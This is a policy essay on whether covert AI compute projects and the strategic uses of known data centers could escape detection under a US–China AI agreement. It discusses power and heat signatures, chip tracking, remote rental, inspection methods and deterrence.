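In the scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to restrain AI development and verify each other's compliance, under an arrangement called Plan A. In one branch, a covert project has computing power of about 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI 2040* assumes a world total of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the project has 0.25 percent of it.

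An H100 with its share of the server uses about 1.3 kilowatts, so 500,000 of them would need about 650 megawatts. The same number of other chips could need more or less.

| Chips with the efficiency of | Kilowatts per H100e | Power for 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 0.84 | 420 MW |
| H100 servers | 1.3 | 650 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | 2.1 | 1,050 MW |

A single 650-megawatt site would rank fifth among the data centers that Epoch AI lists today and would need about 22 cooling towers like the ones in Omaha. Releasing its heat into a river flowing at 20 cubic meters per second would warm the water by almost 8 degrees Celsius. Satellites can now photograph heat in fine detail. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal image with 3.5-meter resolution that shows heat from a bitcoin mine's cooling systems and transformers. An AI data center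 would probably look much the same in such an image.

The project would leave traces in other records too. It would cost about $25 billion by Epoch AI's rule of $38 billion per gigawatt. It would need a power station or a very large grid connection, and construction would take a year or two before the chips started running. The chips would also wear out, and if they lasted about five years, the project would have to obtain the equivalent of 100,000 H100s a year to stay the same size.

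A count of the world's chips might still miss the covert project. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. In the scenario, the other 1 percent would be 2 million H100e, four times the covert project's 500,000. Inspectors would need to account for chips to within about a quarter of a percent to notice a gap that size.

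One of the scenario's authors thinks outsiders would very likely detect a project of this size, but is more confident about the situation in 2040. The scenario assumes that by then, lie detectors and new ways of verifying AI work without exposing secrets have made everyone confident that no covert project exists. These technologies may never work as well as the authors suppose. *Additional research for Plan A* is more cautious about covert projects, noting that team members had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains.

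A commenter on the scenario put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent, but was imagining a smaller project, of about 100,000 chips, in a world where the leading powers had dismantled the AI chip industry. The number is a guess, though a simple calculation can produce a similar figure. If 1,000 people knew about a project and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 63 percent. Halving each person's chance lowers this to 39 percent. The calculation assumes that people act independently and know what they are working on, but governments try to keep workers on secret projects from knowing. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people for fifteen years before Pasechnik defected.

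How much an undetected project would matter also depends on how much computing power everyone else has. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e go to AI research. That is 200 times what the covert project has, so the project would probably make slow progress. If other countries had destroyed most of their chips, even 100,000 hidden chips might give their owner a real advantage.

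### Underground and underwater sites

A government might build underground to avoid detection, as China did during the Third Front. The rock overhead would hide the halls from satellites, but excavated rock, power lines and waste heat can give away any underground plant, including a large data center.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that an underwater site is possible but less likely than an underground or disguised industrial one. It also concludes that observers would have the best chance of detecting an underwater site during construction and maintenance.

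So far, public claims about secret underground AI sites are only suspicions. The essay *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that a military complex in southwest Beijing could conceal a data center campus for developing artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Citing the *Financial Times*, it describes a heavily guarded site of about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, with signs of underground construction.

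Those facts show that the complex has room for a data center, but they fit its stated military purpose just as well, since a wartime command center would also have guards and deep tunnels. Cooling equipment and a power supply far larger than a headquarters needs would be better evidence of a data center. Until someone finds evidence like that, there is reason not to infer much from digging at a guarded site. American analysts suspected that the tunnels at Kumchang-ri housed a nuclear plant, but inspectors found them empty.

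### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives "Compute is detectable" as one reason to verify AI agreements through hardware. The board argues that developing the most advanced AI takes large physical clusters of chips, which are easier to monitor than data and algorithms.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips and their supply chain to "hoping to detect secret data centers". They think secret sites may be hard to find, and that advances in distributed training will let a large project run across many data centers instead of in one large building. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, and only a few companies can make them.

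The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The board compares compute with algorithms, which anyone can copy onto a drive, and even a small data center is conspicuous by comparison. Scher and Thiergart compare two ways of finding compute. They have the better case on that narrower question, at least for chips not yet made. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three companies make the special memory those chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building of any size, whereas searches from outside work less well for smaller buildings.

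Tracking chips requires a reliable starting count, which would be hard to get. Millions of chips were already in use by 2026, and smugglers had moved hundreds of thousands of them despite American export controls. Governments would have to declare their existing chips and let inspectors count them, and someone would still have to look for undeclared chips. If tracking worked from then on, any hidden chips would be a fixed, aging stock that the owner could not replace.

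## Whether the strategic use of known data centers can be hidden

Even if outsiders found every large data center and counted its chips, they would still have to work out who was using them and for what. Inspectors eventually saw reinforced buildings and space for weapons-filling lines at Biopreparat's working drug plants, but the operator of a data center can change its purpose by loading different software.

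### What size and power show

An operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning, train a new model in the afternoon and analyze intercepted messages at night. Training also overlaps with inference, which means running a model to produce output. After pretraining a model on huge amounts of text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the good attempts. Producing those attempts is inference, so a chip may do much the same work during training as it does for a paying customer.

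Epoch AI warns that a site's true cooling capacity may be twice or half its estimate, depending on fan speed, so its estimates of power and computing capacity are also rough. Even a perfect estimate would give only the maximum computing the site could do. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's caution that after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from larger firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and sometimes keep the arrangements for a particular building secret for ordinary business reasons. A government that rented chips in the same way could benefit from the same secrecy without inventing a cover story.

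Capacity does rule some things out. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI work. If a developer gets 40 percent of that speed in practice, and the chips work together without further losses, training runs of two sizes would take about this long:

| Computing power | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 29 days | 289 days |
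| 100,000 H100e | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,475,000 H100e (Colossus 2) | 5 hours | 2 days |

The larger run would therefore occupy a site with 10,000 H100e for most of a year. Colossus 2 could finish it in a weekend, and an observer who saw the site running at full power all year could not tell when the run took place.

### Less compute than outsiders thought

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that outsiders had usually overestimated the compute used to train its Claude models, alongside a post by its chief science officer, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*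 (2026).

Hardware is a poor guide to what a company's models can do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that California and New York both use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models their AI safety laws cover. A threshold based on compute alone would therefore miss some of the strongest models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. The company thinks it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so the same hardware may produce weaker models at other companies.

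The disclosure covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about what the news means for arms control, noted that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26. Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, had put the initial training of one group of smaller Claude models at about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute and now guessed 25,000. An error of a factor of two is respectable for an estimate based on public information, but it is large if a treaty depends on the answer.

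backslashN thought the news was very bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and another commenter thought it made covert projects easier than the authors of *AI 2040* had assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A secret project with enough chips for one training run would have few left for the experiments that make a run efficient, unless it could copy methods that others had already worked out.

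### Models that outsiders cannot see

Rivals can test a model once a company releases it, but a company may use a model internally for months before then, or never release it. Kaplan's post also revealed three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. Anthropic scores its models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 lists the results:

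| Model | Status in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Released | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | Released | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | Released | 179.4 |
| August internal model | Unreleased | 175.8 |
| September internal model | Unreleased | 181.8 |
| November internal model | Unreleased | 186.3 |

The November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released, a larger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic was already using the November model for its own work. A foreign government that judged the company by its products would have underestimated it. If that government also relied on common estimates of Anthropic's training compute, it would have overestimated how much hardware the company needed.

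A discovery in cryptography shows why unreleased models matter to governments. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that "in recent months", while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government had already referred to the discoveries in an announcement on December 2. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

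The companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American encryption standards. But a government that learns of such a weakness first can protect its own systems before others know they need to, and might be able to read other countries' messages. There is no public evidence that the United States used the weaknesses to read other countries' messages.

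This discovery came from routine testing at commercial firms and required no secret building or military budget. Satellite images of the firms' data centers would have looked the same the day before and the day after. Unlike Biopreparat, the companies were not disguising a weapons program. Still, for some weeks or months, a government but not the public knew that two civilian companies had a strategic capability.

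### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use restricted American chips without smuggling them by renting them in a data center in another country and sending its work over the internet. The chips stay at the location listed in the export records, so an inspector who counted them would find none missing.

Renting chips can hide who is using a data center, because the operator knows who the customer is and outsiders generally don't. Even the operator may know only the customer's name and how many chips it has reserved, not what it runs on them. Chinese firms did much of their renting under ordinary contracts, not necessarily to conceal anything, and *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (Haslam, 2026) describes the practice as a workaround to the export controls.

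The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, effective November 19, 2026, that it says is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around controls on physical shipments (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license.

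The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the speeds assumed above, 760 H100s would need about ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP and about one year for 10^25. The limit is therefore strict. It also applies to the combined total of data centers linked to share work, so it is harder to stay below the limit by using several sites.

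However, 760 H100s draw less than a megawatt and may occupy one corner of a much larger building. No satellite could show whether a Chinese customer was using them. The rule depends on contracts, customer checks and what an exporter "knows", much like the chip controls that smugglers used shell companies to evade. It may encourage data center operators to ask more questions, since it applies again if they change how the chips are used after delivery. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

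### China's "dark" compute

In April 2026, a widely repeated news story suggested that China had an enormous hidden pool of computing power. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the Chinese industry ministry's figure for the country's AI computing power with the total for Chinese machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ministry's figure, 1,882 exaflops (one exaflop is 10^18 operations a second), was more than 6,000 times the Top500 total.

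The larger number came from the Chinese government itself, so at least that number was not hidden. The smaller number comes from the Top500, which lists individual supercomputers whose owners choose to submit a test result, so it doesn't estimate China's total compute. According to Jon Peddie Research, China had submitted no results since 2019. The test also uses 64-bit numbers, and most AI chips are much faster with shorter ones. Chinese officials gave an earlier national total, 788 exaflops for June 2025, at 16 bits, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025).

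The ratio means little because a single submission can change it so much. If 1,882 exaflops was 6,000 times the Chinese total on the list, that total was about 0.3 exaflops. In June 2026 a Chinese supercomputer called LineShine entered the list in first place with 2.198 exaflops, The Stack reported. This raised the Chinese total to about 2.5 exaflops and cut the ratio to about 750, although China's real computing power had barely changed. Colossus 2, whose location is public, has about 1,460 exaflops by the 16-bit measure, more than 600 times LineShine's score.

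Independent counts of AI chips are a better comparison. If the ministry's figure also refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.9 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e was about a third of China's total at the end of 2025, which puts that total at about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts legal purchases from foreign suppliers at another 460,000, and most of the rest would presumably be Chinese chips.

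The two totals agree surprisingly well, perhaps partly by luck. The official figure more than doubled in under a year, which may reflect a change in what officials count as well as new construction. An older Chinese total, in CSET's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, was itself an estimate based on servers. A secret military computer might be missing from both counts. The comparison gives no reason to believe in a hidden pool thousands of times larger than the known one, but it also doesn't show what the 1.9 million are used for.

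### What inspectors would need

To check how a known data center is used, inspectors have to confirm that the operator's account of its work is true and complete. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do this. Three use technology: security features in the chips that record what they do, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

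The sensor-based method applies material accounting to computation. The operator declares each job it ran, and inspectors repeat some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust to check the results. They also use the sensors to estimate the data center's total work, which the declared jobs must add up to. Suppose the sensors indicate 72 million chip-hours in a month, and the operator can document 65 million. Before asking about the other 7 million, the inspectors would have to know how large an innocent measurement error could be, as they do with uranium.

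At the largest companies, even a small auditing error could hide a large amount of computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes to research and how much to customers. They argue that determined cheating could defeat their basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of the company's compute, a company with 1 million H100e would have 60,000 unaccounted for, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. The audit would still be very useful for its intended purpose of checking whether a company had shifted most of its chips from research to customers.

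*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that if governments adopted rules on data center computations today, nobody could verify compliance. It estimates that verification would be possible after about five years of serious effort. Governments would need to install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a shared data center, checked by both sides, to analyze the results without revealing secrets. The forecast assumes political cooperation and engineering progress. But the report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites, so its conclusion does not depend on training staying in a few large buildings.

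Even perfect accounting would show only whether the rule had been followed. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could prove a model took fewer than a certain number of operations without settling whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that operation counts are an even weaker guide to danger.

Secrecy is the main political obstacle to inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that the information inspectors need is hard to separate from information that states and companies want to protect. The same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector who checks its logs could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites support national security work. A government that fears this will allow less access, and its rival, left with more doubt, will demand more.

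Daley compares this with the talks on a nuclear test ban in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that would have required inspectors.

### What exists today

The methods that rely on people are the closest of the six to being ready. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple to set up, though the programs' value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Some chips already have basic security features, but a determined state could probably get around the current technical methods.

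For now, outsiders depend mostly on what companies agree to reveal. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute as one of three measures. In late November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next major model. Its chips could do other work in the meantime, so nobody could confirm the delay by watching its data centers.

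Outside assessors can examine a company's work much more closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so access alone did not remove the doubt. The arrangement was voluntary, and both organizations were American. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory, or an American inspector in a Chinese one, would face far more suspicion.

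### Commercial growth and its witnesses

A fast-growing AI industry provides ready cover because large chip purchases have an obvious explanation. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent that quarter, which is too small for an outsider to find in the accounts.

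On the other hand, more people can see what a commercial firm is doing than can see inside a closed state program. Investors want to know what the firm spends, which is one reason outsiders can estimate the totals. Suppliers know what they delivered, customers notice if service slows because chips are busy elsewhere, and employees can take what they know to a competitor. The two companies' discoveries in cryptography suggest another obstacle to secrecy. Once two firms have separately found the same kind of thing, a government that wants to keep it secret needs both to stay quiet, and other laboratories may find it too.

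These witnesses are better at revealing scale than purpose. An investor sees the total cost and a chip supplier sees the delivery, but neither sees what the chips are used for. Customers see only the chips that serve them. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 66 percent of its compute to make its models more capable, and no customer would notice if part of that went to a government project. Employees are the exception, since some of them have to know what they are training. Whether they are willing to speak depends on the country they live in, and Baker and colleagues list protecting whistleblowers from their own governments as one of the practical problems to solve.

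The cover therefore works best for a project that uses a small part of a large company's compute and involves few people. It would work less well if a state took over most of a company's capacity, because customers would lose service and investors would lose revenue.

### Whether rivals can see enough to deter each other

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to avoid a dangerous AI race, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state came close to building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project. Expecting this, no state would try to build it alone. The proposal depends on states knowing what their rivals are doing.

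Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that the threat works only if states can observe one another's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents acknowledge. The events of late 2026 support him. Outsiders misjudged how much compute was used for released models, did not know how strong the unreleased ones were until Anthropic told them, and learned of the cryptographic discoveries only after the US government had decided how to respond. A state waiting for a visible sign that its rival was close could easily have waited too long.

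Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They expect states to threaten any project they see as an imminent threat to their survival. If they are right, deterrence may not need precise observation, since a government unsure how much its rival can see might hold back anyway.

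But a state that acts on what it perceives can also be wrong. In 1998 the United States destroyed the al-Shifa drug factory based on a single soil sample. A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's data center might know only the building's size, its power use and a rumor about an unreleased model. All of that would also fit a company that was serving more customers.
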